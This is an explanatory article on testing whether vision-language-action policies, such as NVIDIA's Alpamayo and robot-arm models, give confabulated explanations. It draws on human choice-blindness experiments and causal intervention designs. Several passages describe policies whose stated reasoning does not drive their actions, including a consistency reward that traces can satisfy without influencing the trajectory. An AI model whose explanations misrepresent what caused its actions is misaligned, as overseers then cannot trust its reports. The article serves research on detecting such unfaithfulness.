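# Testing whether robot policies' verbal explanations are confabulated after the fact

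## How a robot policy comes to explain its actions

A robot or a self-driving car may run on a policy, a trained system that turns sensor data and instructions into movements. Some policies also produce sentences that give reasons for those movements, which developers present as explanations. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that a car that can state its reasons could offer the transparency that regulators and the public want. It offers that transparency only if the stated reasons are connected to what caused the car's movements.

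In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) give the example of a car whose policy writes that it will yield at a junction but, in the same step, outputs a path that accelerates straight through. They also found real mismatches between text and path in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy made by NVIDIA. They collected 150 pairs of text and path from it and kept the 100 whose text was accurate, safe and coherent. In 26 of these, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre; one path turned left into the curb. They chose the scenes for variety, so 26% is not an estimate for ordinary driving. The text can also be wrong when the movement is right. *Language2Drive* (2026) records a run in which Alpamayo 1.5 was instructed to keep its lane and did so, but described a lane change.

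The other 74 pairs are harder to interpret. If a car's policy writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian and the car then slows, the sentence may have caused the slowing, or the pedestrian in the camera image may have caused both, with the sentence having no effect. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Psychologists call it confabulation when people, without meaning to deceive, give a reason that is not grounded in what caused their behaviour. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they did not make, offer a way to look for confabulation in machines. How to run such a test depends on where the policy's words come from.

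### Words before, beside and after the action

Most robot policies that explain their actions in text are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers take a model trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of people controlling robots or cars, until it outputs movements. A VLA takes in camera images and an instruction, often with a record of the machine's own recent motion. For a robot arm, it typically outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movements. For a car, it outputs a trajectory, which is the positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds. The simplest way to generate movements, described in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), is to divide each movement into numbered bins and treat the bins as extra words, so that the model generates a movement just as it generates a sentence.

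When a policy produces words and movements in the same output, a developer can place the explanation before the action. The policy then writes a reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, and computes the action with the trace as part of its input. In the robot-arm policies that Chen and colleagues studied, the trace divides the task into subtasks, names the next movement and gives the positions of the gripper and the objects. Writing the trace slowed such policies to 1 to 1.2 actions a second, compared with 3.5 or more for the same kind of policy without a trace.

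A policy can also output its reasons separately from its actions. Chen and colleagues trained one policy on batches split evenly between examples that map images to reasons and examples that map images to actions, then ran it without any text. If asked for reasons, such a policy would probably give sensible ones, since both outputs come from the same network. But the reasons are not an input to the action, so they cannot have influenced it.

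A policy gives a retrospective explanation after it has acted, when someone asks why it acted as it did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) does something close to this with Alpamayo 1.5. Its prompts ask which objects in a scene are influencing the driving and request a few sentences of reasoning, separately from the task of predicting the trajectory. The policy computes this kind of answer afresh. Unless the tester also feeds in the internal states from the earlier step, the policy has only the images, the question and any record of the movement in the prompt, which is about what a bystander would have.

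### One planning step in Alpamayo

Alpamayo generates its reasoning in words before the action, and researchers have tested it more than any other driving policy of this kind. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper introducing it, describes each planning step as a sequence of camera images, the car's recent motion, the reasoning trace, and the trajectory, with each item depending on everything before it. Alpamayo splits this computation between two networks.

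Cosmos-Reason, a language model that accepts images, does all the processing up to the end of the trace. It converts the images, the motion history and a text prompt into tokens (the small units such models process), then writes the trace one token at a time, basing each on the inputs and the tokens already written. As the model processes a token, every layer stores numbers in the KV cache (short for "keys and values") that let the model retrieve information about that token later. By the end of the trace, the cache holds entries for the images, the motion history, the prompt and the trace itself.

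A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* how each layer of the action expert reads the full cache of the matching layer of the language model. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it over ten rounds into 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

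If $x$ stands for the inputs, $c$ for the trace and $a$ for the trajectory, then in the notation of Manalu and colleagues the step is

$$c \sim p_\theta(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p_\theta(a \mid c, x).$$

The bar means "given", so the trajectory depends on the trace and the inputs, while the trace depends on the inputs alone. The language model's states feed into the action expert but not the reverse, so the words at a given step cannot depend on that step's action, which does not exist yet. They can depend on earlier steps, however, because the car plans again many times a second and its recent motion is part of $x$. The model may therefore generate a trace with a plan to brake when the car has already been braking for a while.

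This order does not make the trace a cause of the action. The inputs $x$ also appear in the second expression, so the action expert can rely on the images and motion history and make little use of the trace. As indirect evidence, Kim and colleagues estimated how much removing each part of the language model would damage the trace and how much it would damage the trajectory. The two rankings largely agreed through the first 22 of 36 layers and then diverged. In the late layers, the parts that mattered for the trace mainly processed text, while those that mattered for the trajectory also used images and motion history. Pruning the model based only on importance to the trace preserved the trace but made the trajectory worse. These results estimate which parts matter, but they do not establish whether changing the words in the trace would change the trajectory.

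The model may also choose a manoeuvre before it writes the first word of the trace. In training, the language model itself learns to output a coarse version of the trajectory right after the trace. Encoding the coming manoeuvre in its internal states would help with this, and it may do so as soon as it has processed the images. The trace would then be a rationalisation of a decision already made, even though it comes before the trajectory.

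Imitation training does not tie words to movement either. It pushes the trace towards the recorded trace and the trajectory towards the recorded trajectory, but never compares the trace the policy writes with the trajectory it outputs. The Alpamayo-R1 paper acknowledges that contradictions can result. To reduce them, it adds a round of reinforcement learning that scores the policy's own outputs. One score measures consistency. A program translates the trajectory into simple motions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the trace, and awards 1 if the two agree on both speed and steering and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports that consistency rose by 37%. But a policy can learn to get this reward either by following its trace or by writing traces that better predict a path the images determine anyway, so a trace with no influence on the path could still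 score 1.

### Where the reasons come from

A recording of someone steering a car or a robot arm contains images and movements but usually no reasons, so developers add the reasons later. According to Chen and colleagues, they typically have other AI models annotate the recorded movements. The developers then place this text before the action and train the policy to reproduce both in that order. The policy therefore learns to give the reason first, although the annotating model wrote it after seeing the movement. Driving researchers do the same. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes a system, DriveMA, whose short action labels come from the human driver's future motion, although the finished policy has to produce the label before the trajectory.

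What the policy learns from, then, is a reason composed after the fact for somebody else's act.

NVIDIA built its Chain of Causation dataset to correct some of these problems. The Alpamayo-R1 paper identifies three faults in earlier driving data. Some traces were vague and only advised caution. Some cited conditions irrelevant to the manoeuvre, such as sunny weather or wide roads. Others gave as a cause something that happened after the decision, because annotators could often see the whole clip.

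The new procedure centres on a keyframe, usually about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. Human annotators first watch only the two seconds before the keyframe and list whatever might matter, such as a red light or a pedestrian at the kerb. They then watch the six seconds after it and choose the first thing the car does from a closed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering (at most one of each). They write a trace that links this decision to causes on their earlier list, and a different annotator checks the result.

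People verified only about a tenth of the data, which comprised 700,000 video segments. For the rest, NVIDIA prompted models such as GPT-5 with the video, the car's trajectory and its motions, and instructed them to take causes from the first two seconds and use the later six to identify the decision. To check quality, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and the structured traces scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 was grading the kind of text it had helped write, but its answers matched those of human raters 92% of the time.

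This is an improvement because it makes it much harder to mistake a later event for a cause. With the automatic labels, though, the safeguard is only an instruction, because the labelling model has the whole clip in its input. The decision is still inferred from what the driver did next, and nobody asked the driver. If someone slowed down because a passenger spoke, the trace will be about the nearest plausible object. Even a perfect label would only give the driver's reason for braking in that scene. A policy can learn both to write that reason and to brake there without the reason playing any part in its braking.

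### The policies that researchers have tested

**Alpamayo R1 and 1.5** use the design above and write a short trace that links a decision to its cause. The R1 paper describes reinforcement learning, but Manalu and colleagues report that the R1 model they tested had only supervised training, and that 1.5 differs only in adding reinforcement learning. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *VLADriveBench* that 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. If they are right, a difference between the two versions cannot simply be attributed to reinforcement learning.

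**ORION**, another driving policy, produces its text in three rounds of question and answer: a description of the scene, the important objects, and the driving decision. Its planner generates a trajectory from a planning token, a compressed set of numbers from the language model, and does not take the text as input.

**DeepThinkVLA**, which controls a robot arm, writes its reasoning trace word by word and then outputs a whole chunk of actions at once. It was trained first on annotated demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded task success.

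Commercial robot models differ in whether they output text as well as actions. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Gemini Robotics 1.5 as a VLA that thinks before acting, and the specifications in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* list both text and action as outputs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* lists only action for a later model that runs on the robot itself. The company also uses separate models for different work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* describes a VLA for motor control and another model, Gemini Robotics ER, for reasoning and planning. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that the July 2026 version of ER can call a VLA as a tool.

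Parada (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, as the company's most capable VLA. It worked in such a pair in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where ER kept track of the overall job while 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch. It is unconfirmed whether 2.5 also writes its own trace before it moves. A tester would need to find this out first, because if the robot's explanations come from ER, they come from a network that did not compute the movements.

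## The experiments on people and what they found

Psychologists have the same problem with people. People usually give sensible reasons for their choices, but nobody else can directly check whether those were the real reasons. Experimenters get around this by setting up the choice so that they know something about it that the person choosing doesn't.

### Identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known experiment, they posed as consumer researchers in a shopping mall and laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The passers-by who judged the stockings did not know they were identical. According to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, they favoured the right-most pair over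 the left-most by four to one.

The experimenters asked people for their reasons and also asked directly whether the position of the stockings might have made a difference. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position unprompted, virtually everybody denied its influence when prompted, and people offered all sorts of other reasons. A replication should leave the direct question until last, because it reveals the answer. The items should also be shuffled, so that a flaw in one of them is not mistaken for an effect of position.

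Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking up the actual cause. A place in a row is not a plausible reason for choosing a pair of stockings. If they are right, an outsider should be able to explain the choice about as well. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes the test that followed from this idea. One group acts and explains its behaviour, while a control group gets only a general description of the situation and predicts how people would react. If the first group is no more accurate about the causes than the second, its explanations show no sign of inside knowledge.

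Tests of robot policies copy this comparison with an observer control, a second model that sees the same images and text as the policy but not its internal states. In the human experiments, the scores alone did not settle where the answers came from, because people with access to their own mental states may still report them badly and an observer may guess well. Research on people had stalled by the late 1980s.

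*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the philosophical objection that the sceptical conclusion confuses a decision process with the causes of that process. A shopper who says the last pair felt smoother may be accurately reporting how the comparison went, without knowing what influenced it. The objection has some force, but anyone who used the shopper's answer to predict the next choice would still get it wrong.

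In another design, the experimenter uses a long run of decisions to estimate statistically how much weight a person gives to each attribute, then compares these estimates with the weights the person reports. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) cites a 1971 study by Slovic and Lichtenstein in which the correlation between the two sets of weights was as low as 0.34 for 13 stockbrokers. People's reports have been much more accurate in some other tasks, and the low accuracy may be partly due to asking about a whole block of decisions at the end instead of after each one.

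### Swapped faces

The evidence from the stocking experiment is a pattern across many shoppers. Some who took the right-most pair might have taken it anyway, so the pattern can't prove any one shopper's explanation wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, designed an experiment that could show that an individual's explanation was wrong.

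An experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant points to the more attractive one. On a swap trial, each photograph has a second card hidden behind it that shows the other face. The experimenter lays the pictures face down and slides the card hidden behind the chosen photograph to the participant, while a sleeve covers the photograph itself. The participant picks up the card, sees the face they rejected, and immediately explains why they chose it.

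Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs, three of which were swap trials at fixed places in the sequence. The experimenter asked for reasons on these three trials and on three unswapped ones. Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to view each pair. Some saw pairs of fairly similar faces, and others saw pairs that looked little alike.

Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including swaps they reported only in an interview afterwards brought the total to no more than 26%. Unlimited time raised the detection rate somewhat, but the similarity of the faces made no difference. People who catch one swap start watching for others, so the researchers also recalculated the rates without the trials that followed a first detection, which lowered them further.

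Three raters, who did not know which trials were swapped, then scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. Swapped and unswapped trials scored similarly on all three. Some explanations were confabulated, because they cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others clearly came from the original choice, as when a participant praised a woman's smile although the woman in the swapped-in photograph looked solemn. Still others were too general to assign to either face. A swap trial therefore exposes a confabulation only when the stated reason fits only one of the two options.

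Raters can miss things, so in 2006 Johansson and colleagues compared the wording of explanations from swapped and unswapped trials. They collected new explanations from 80 people. Some simply answered, and others were encouraged to talk for up to a minute. After removing detected swaps and unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations from unswapped trials and 163 from swapped ones. They counted hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives, tenses and pronouns, which liars tend to use less.

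Only two differences were statistically significant, both in the longer explanations. On swap trials people used slightly fewer nouns (7.8% of words against 8.9%) and fewer positive adjectives (3.7% against 4.7%). Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of comparisons. Finding so few differences does not prove that there are no others, because insensitive measures could miss them. But the same kind of analysis found more than twenty differences between the explanations of men and women, so the measures were not especially insensitive.

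### Jam, politics and later choices

Vogel counts at least 60 studies that have replicated choice blindness. In one, experimenters invited supermarket customers to taste two jams or smell two teas and pick a favourite. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes how the jars had a concealed chamber, which let the experimenters switch the contents before customers sampled their favourite again and explained their choice. Customers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or mango and Pernod, they detected fewer than half. Vogel reports that the effect also held when customers expected to receive the product they had picked.

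Hall and colleagues used a conjuring trick on paper to study opinions. In 2012 they gave people a "self-transforming survey", which reversed some of the moral attitudes they had just stated. In 2013 they altered voters' answers about politics and reported shifts in attitudes and voting intentions. In both studies, people justified positions they had not originally held.

People catch some kinds of swap easily. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps. Adults who had answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, caught almost every alteration. People with strong views on an issue also notice more swaps than people who care little about it. A tester looking for confabulation therefore needs options that the subject could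 plausibly have chosen.

Accepting a swap can also change what people choose later. In another face experiment reported by Johansson and colleagues, participants judged the same pairs twice. They picked the same face both times for 93% of the unswapped pairs but only 56% of the swapped ones. In at least one other study, such a shift lasted a week or more.

### Actions the speaker did not control

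In some patients with severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. The right hemisphere can then receive information and act on it without that information reaching the left hemisphere, which handles most speech. According to Vogel's summary of this research, patients still explained the resulting actions, without realising that they were making up the reasons. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere works as an "interpreter", putting together a plausible explanation for behaviour even when it has no information about the cause.

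Of all the human cases, this one is the most like a robot whose explanations come from a separate network.

People with intact brains can also be wrong about their own movements as they make them. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) describe a 1998 experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod in which participants moved a stylus to a target. They could not see their hand, only its path on a screen. The experimenters distorted the displayed path, so participants had to bend their real movement to keep the displayed one on course. They made the correction but seemed unaware of it as long as they reached the target.

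Logan and Crump found a similar mismatch between what skilled typists reported and how they behaved. Their program secretly corrected some typing errors and inserted others. The typists took credit for the corrections and blame for the insertions, but they slowed down only after errors they had actually typed.

Vogel and colleagues then varied movement and outcome separately in a choice blindness task. Eighty people looked at two faces for three seconds before a program covered both with card backs. Participants dragged a cursor to the card covering the face they preferred, saw a face appear there, and could press a button to say they preferred the other one. The program sometimes swapped the faces, sometimes moved the cursor to the wrong side, and sometimes did both. When it did both, participants got the face they wanted through a movement they had not intended.

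| What the program changed | Face shown | Participants who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Preferred | 1.6% of trials |
| The faces | Not preferred | 23% |
| The cursor's path | Not preferred | 73% |
| Both | Preferred | 59% |

In the last condition, most people rejected the face they had wanted, with great confidence. They seem to have inferred their choice partly from their hand movement. That helps explain why the card trick works so well, since in that trick the participant's hand moves exactly as intended. It also matters for robots, because a policy that takes its own recent motion as an input has a comparable clue that something is wrong.

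### Made up, changed or unspoken

Researchers disagree about what participants are doing when they explain a face they did not choose. They might be making up a reason, as people perhaps always do. They might have come to prefer the new face, in which case their reason could accurately describe that preference. Or they might have noticed the swap and kept quiet.

In their 2005 paper, Johansson and colleagues considered the radical idea that people normally confabulate their reasons. If explanations on swap trials look just like ordinary ones, perhaps the claim that people report their reasons truthfully is the one that needs an argument. Vogel looked for support for this by scanning the brains of 57 people while they silently explained their choices, and comparing undetected swap trials with unswapped ones. On the swap trials he found more activity in regions that people use to work out what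 others are thinking, and in regions involved in checking memories and controlling thought. All the extra activity was on the right, which fits poorly with Gazzaniga's idea of an interpreter in the left hemisphere.

The scans showed no extra activity in unswapped trials compared with swapped ones. Vogel takes this to mean that people interpret themselves in both cases but have to work harder after a swap. The scans are consistent with that, but comparing two conditions shows only where they differ, so it could easily miss a process that gives people real access to their reasons.

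Guided interviews are evidence against the radical version, that people have no access at all to how they chose. In a 2013 study by Petitmengin and colleagues, an interviewer helped some participants describe how they had made their choice. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports that these participants detected 80% of swaps, compared with 33% for those without the interview. Careful questioning should not help this much if people have no such access. However, the interview may have only fixed the chosen face in memory, which would improve detection without revealing any reasons. The few explanations that described the original face are harder to dismiss, because those participants had clearly retained something about their first choice.

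These experiments support a narrower conclusion, that people can produce a fluent reason for a choice they did not make. An equally fluent reason on an unswapped trial could come from what led to the choice or from the same kind of guesswork.

The drop from 93% to 56% when people chose again supports the view that their preferences changed. Participants who feel unsure of a choice also report fewer swaps, which fits this view. Some of Grassi and colleagues' participants volunteered that a decision had been a coin toss, and one first called both pictures similar, then found the swapped-in one more vivid.

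The timing weakens this evidence. Participants chose again only after defending the swapped face, so defending it may have created the preference rather than expressed one they already had. In the cursor experiment, participants accepted 77% of the ordinary face swaps, but their later choices showed no statistically significant shift. Vogel also cites work in which autistic participants missed swaps as often as others did, while their preferences changed less. People can evidently accept a swap without coming to prefer the swapped face, so a lasting change of preference cannot explain every accepted swap.

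The idea that people notice the swaps but don't mention them has gained the most support recently. Grassi and colleagues used colour photographs on a computer and showed participants each picture they had supposedly chosen for five seconds before asking for reasons. Eight of the 30 trials were swaps. The 41 participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The experimenters then told them about the manipulation and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the unswapped pairs.

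Ten participants had not mentioned any swap at the time. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the pictures on the screen. They knew they had not chosen those pictures, so they were playing along rather than confabulating.

Pupil size showed a similar pattern. Pupils widen with surprise, and participants' pupils widened more on swap trials than on unswapped ones, whether or not the participant reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues say they have conclusive evidence that participants noticed swaps they didn't report.

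The evidence is strong for photographs that people can study and remember, but much weaker for faces, which choice blindness studies have used more than any other material. When the same team tested 23 people with black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps. This is partly because the memory test worked badly with faces, since participants also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had reported. Their pupils also widened at swaps they neither reported nor identified afterwards. That could mean that the memory test missed some swaps participants had noticed, or that pupils respond to mismatches people are not aware of.

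Vogel's online face experiment also gives direct evidence that people miss swaps. Vogel told half of the 200 participants that swaps would occur and asked them to try to spot them. This group still missed 24% of swaps, and people following that instruction had no obvious reason to hide a swap they noticed. The other half, who got no warning, missed 58%. Their higher rate could mean that they noticed some swaps without saying so, or just that they paid less attention.

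Measures of how much someone wants to please others have mostly not predicted detection. Petter Johansson also told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment showed participants had not simply been afraid to speak up.

The pupil and brain measures have not settled the matter, partly because the two sides describe the same results differently. Vogel sees very little difference in pupil size between undetected swaps and unswapped trials in a 2023 eye-tracking study by Pärnamets and colleagues. Grassi and colleagues write that pupils widened on all swap trials, including unreported ones, though less than on detected swaps. They also cite Vogel's brain scans as evidence that swaps activate regions that monitor for errors. Vogel's own summary is that this activity accompanied detected swaps and did not appear in the same analysis for missed ones.

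Trust in the experimenter also affects whether people report a swap. Marchant and colleagues had 77 students judge 15 pairs of faces on a computer, with swaps on trials 7, 10 and 14. After trial 8, most saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor playing a researcher then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting he lacked the skills. On trial 10, 44% of those who met the incompetent researcher reported the swap, compared with 11% of those who met the competent one and 13% of a group who saw no error. The groups had been about equal before the error, and the difference was no longer significant by trial 14.

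This experiment does not show whether people noticed more swaps or were more willing to mention them. A bungling researcher gives people both a reason to look harder and an easy explanation for a wrong picture. Either way, the rate at which people accept swaps depends partly on how much they trust the set-up, so 13%, or any other detection rate, is not a fixed property of human self-knowledge.

### Three manipulations a tester can borrow

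In the face experiments, the tester lets the subject choose a face, presents a different one as the subject's choice and asks for the reason. Researchers have since used the same method with people who rate AI answers and with language models. The tester also needs unswapped trials with the same question to tell whether the explanations on swap trials are unusual. Researchers disagree about whether subjects notice swaps without saying so, so the tester should look for detection in behaviour or internal signals as well as in the answer, and should ask again afterwards whether the subject noticed.

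Hall and colleagues could alter an opinion that someone had written down, but nobody can replace one reason with another in a person's deliberation before the person acts. Robots are better subjects for this kind of test because a policy's reasoning trace is text, so a tester can rewrite it and see whether the robot's movement changes.

Adding a hidden cause follows the stocking experiment. The tester introduces something that influences the choice but that nobody would think to give as a reason, then checks whether the explanation mentions it. Nisbett and Wilson could show the influence of position only across many shoppers, but a tester can run a policy on the same scene with and without the added cause, as many times as necessary. The tester has to make this comparison before judging the explanation, because leaving out the added cause matters only if it affected the policy's movements.

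## Stating the hypothesis and choosing a policy and a task

To say an explanation is confabulated is to make a claim about causes, and testing it requires predictions that could prove wrong. For example, a robot arm at a table with a red cup and a blue cup is told to "pick up a cup". The policy writes that it will take the red cup because that cup is closer, then takes it. The explanation fits the action, but to find out whether the two are causally linked, the tester has to change one and see what happens to the other.

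### Three causal structures

Let $o$ stand for the observation (the camera images and the instruction), $z$ for the text and $a$ for the action. In the cup scene, $a$ is only the choice between red and blue. The gripper's exact path always depends on the image, because a sentence like "take the red cup" does not give the cup's position.

In a causal chain, $o \to z \to a$, the image affects the action through the text. For example, the policy infers from the image that the red cup is closer, outputs this as text, and takes the red cup because of that text. In a common-cause structure, $o \to z$ and $o \to a$, the image affects the text and the action separately. In a reversed chain, $o \to a \to z$, the policy selects the action first and then generates a reason to fit it.

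Developers sometimes build one of these structures into a policy. *RT-VLA* (2026) describes a driving policy that steers without running its language branch. After a failure, engineers can feed the logged camera frames to the language branch and get comments on the scene, the risks and the intended manoeuvre. These comments are generated after the car has moved, so they cannot have influenced the driving decision.

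*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that is close to a reversed chain. Its explanation generator takes the controller's acceleration and change of course as inputs, along with image features. Kim and colleagues call an explanation a rationalisation if it only justifies the behaviour afterwards, and introspective if it draws on the controller's internal state. To get introspective explanations, they tied the generator's attention to the parts of the image that the controller attended to, but the generator still received the finished action.

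The notation $do(z')$ means that the tester sets the text to $z'$ from outside, whatever the policy would have written. This differs from waiting for the policy to write $z'$ by itself. In a reversed chain, a sentence about the red cup is excellent evidence that the arm took the red cup, but overwriting the sentence will not move the arm. Likewise, $do(a')$ means that the tester replaces the policy's action with $a'$, for example by giving it a record in which it took the blue cup. The structures then make these predictions:

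| Structure | After replacing the text | After replacing the action |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | $P(a \mid o, do(z')) = P(a \mid z')$ | $P(z \mid o, do(a')) = P(z \mid o)$ |
| Common cause | $P(a \mid o, do(z')) = P(a \mid o)$ | $P(z \mid o, do(a')) = P(z \mid o)$ |
| Reversed chain | $P(a \mid o, do(z')) = P(a \mid o)$ | $P(z \mid o, do(a')) = P(z \mid a')$ |

If the arm switches cups when the tester rewrites the text, the text had some influence on the action. If the arm does not switch, the tester cannot tell whether the action produced the text or something else produced both without also replacing the action.

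A reasoning trace comes before the action, so it cannot be part of a reversed chain within a single step. If a hidden decision produces both the trace and the action, replacing the text leaves the action unchanged, as it would with a common cause, because the words have no effect in either case.

Neither manipulation tests whether the stated reason is true. A policy may correctly name a pedestrian as the reason it brakes even if its words have no influence on the braking. Manalu and colleagues therefore distinguish whether the trajectory follows the stated reasoning from whether the reasoning reflects what produces the trajectory.

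If the policy's explanations for its choice of cup are confabulated, three predictions follow, and each can fail independently. Changing the cup named in the trace will not change the cup the arm takes. If the tester presents a different cup as the policy's choice, the policy will give a reason for choosing it. If something the tester controls influences the choice, the explanation will not mention it.

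### Measuring a degree of influence

Real policies mix these structures, and the mixture can change with the task. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested language models on maths and logic problems. In one test, they replaced digits in a model's written reasoning. In another, they kept the reasoning fixed and added a misleading hint to the instruction. On word problems, changing the digits cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 74% to 2% and the hint made no real difference, so they classed the structure as a causal chain. On addition of long numbers, changing the digits barely affected the same model's accuracy (78% to 76%), but the hint cut it to 23%, so they classed the structure as a common cause.

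These classes depend on which effects are statistically significant, and a significant effect can be small. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe a language model's usual behaviour as "a mixture of reasoning and explaining" and report each effect as a share of the largest effect possible. For GPT-4, scrambling the reasoning had 95% of the possible effect on multiplication and 12% on a set of logic problems. Both count as causal chains, so the label covers very different amounts of influence. They warn against comparing such percentages across different kinds of edit.

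With two cups, a tester can measure the text's influence by subtracting one rate from another:

$$E = P(\text{red} \mid o, do(z_{\text{red}})) - P(\text{red} \mid o, do(z_{\text{blue}}))$$

$E$ is how often the arm takes the red cup when the tester writes "red", minus how often it does so when the tester writes "blue". It is 1 if the text fully decides the choice, 0 if the text has no influence, and negative if the arm tends to do the opposite. If the two rates are 75% and 45%, $E$ is 0.30, which means the text has some influence but does not fully decide the choice. The margin of error is about 0.13 if each rate comes from 100 runs.

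The measure has to check whether the action changes in the direction the altered text describes, because text can affect movement regardless of its meaning. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found that replacing DeepThinkVLA's traces with gibberish changed its gripper command in 22% of action chunks. Reversing the stated action, such as from "grasp" to "release", changed the command in 19%. A tester who counted any change as evidence of a causal chain would also have to count the changes caused by gibberish.

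### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

Developers usually add reasoning to make a robot perform better. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. Reasoning can have either property without the other.

Chen and colleagues give the clearest example of reasoning that helps a policy without determining its actions. They trained a robot-arm policy on written reasons but left the reasons out of some training examples, so that it could also act without writing any. On LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks, it succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing reasons, compared with 90.8% for a policy that wrote them first. Both did better than a similar policy trained without reasons. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on reasons, so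 a policy's success after writing its reasons is poor evidence that it used them.

On more varied real-robot tasks, however, writing the reasons did help, mainly because without them the policy picked up the wrong objects or hit obstacles. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses the same training method to separate the usefulness of text in training from the policy's dependence on it at run time, and finds that descriptions of movements improved control more than high-level descriptions of the task did.

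Foutter and colleagues looked at whether better driving went with better reasoning in Alpamayo. On 200 samples, an annotator compared the model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often had the more accurate trajectory even where its reasoning was no better or had got worse. Faithful reasoning can also make performance worse, if the policy misreads a scene, writes down its mistake and acts on it.

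### What consistency can prove

Foutter and colleagues also distinguish mechanistic from behavioural faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness concerns what happens when someone intervenes on the text, as with $do(z')$. A tester can assess behavioural faithfulness just from what the policy writes and does. Because interventions are hard to use as a training target, Foutter and colleagues look for an observable property that every mechanistically faithful policy must have.

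Their driving policy writes a trace in three parts: a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a manoeuvre ($z_3$), such as keeping the lane or turning right. They define a faithful policy as one in which each part depends only on the part just before it:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\, p(z_2 \mid z_1)\, p(z_3 \mid z_2)\, p(a \mid z_3)$$

The policy is mechanistically faithful if replacing any part of the trace affects the action only through the parts that follow. For the manoeuvre, this means

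$$p(a \mid o, z_1, z_2, do(z_3')) = p(a \mid z_3').$$

If a tester overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, even if everything in the image favours keeping the lane.

They then check five pairs for consistency: the image and the description, the description and the justification, the justification and the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the trajectory, and the justification and the trajectory. Let $R(u,v)$ be 1 if the pair $(u,v)$ is consistent and 0 if not. The whole output counts as consistent only if all five values are 1.

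Faithfulness requires consistency. In a mechanistically faithful policy, each part comes from the one before it, so neighbouring parts must be consistent. The justification and the trajectory are not neighbours, but they are connected only through the manoeuvre, so everything in the trajectory must trace back to the justification and this pair must be consistent too. All five values are therefore 1, and so is their product.

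Consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but not sufficient. A policy can compute its trajectory directly from the image and still write a trace that passes every consistency check. This can happen if the policy produces the trace and the trajectory separately from the same image (a common-cause structure), or if it derives the trace from the trajectory (a reversed chain).

The argument assumes a perfect judge of consistency, but in practice the judge is a trained critic. It also assumes that no information bypasses the text. That is a strong assumption for driving, because "turn right" does not describe the shape of the junction, and a car that planned its path from those words alone would probably hit the kerb. The assumption is more reasonable if $a$ stands only for the manoeuvre, or only for the choice of cup.

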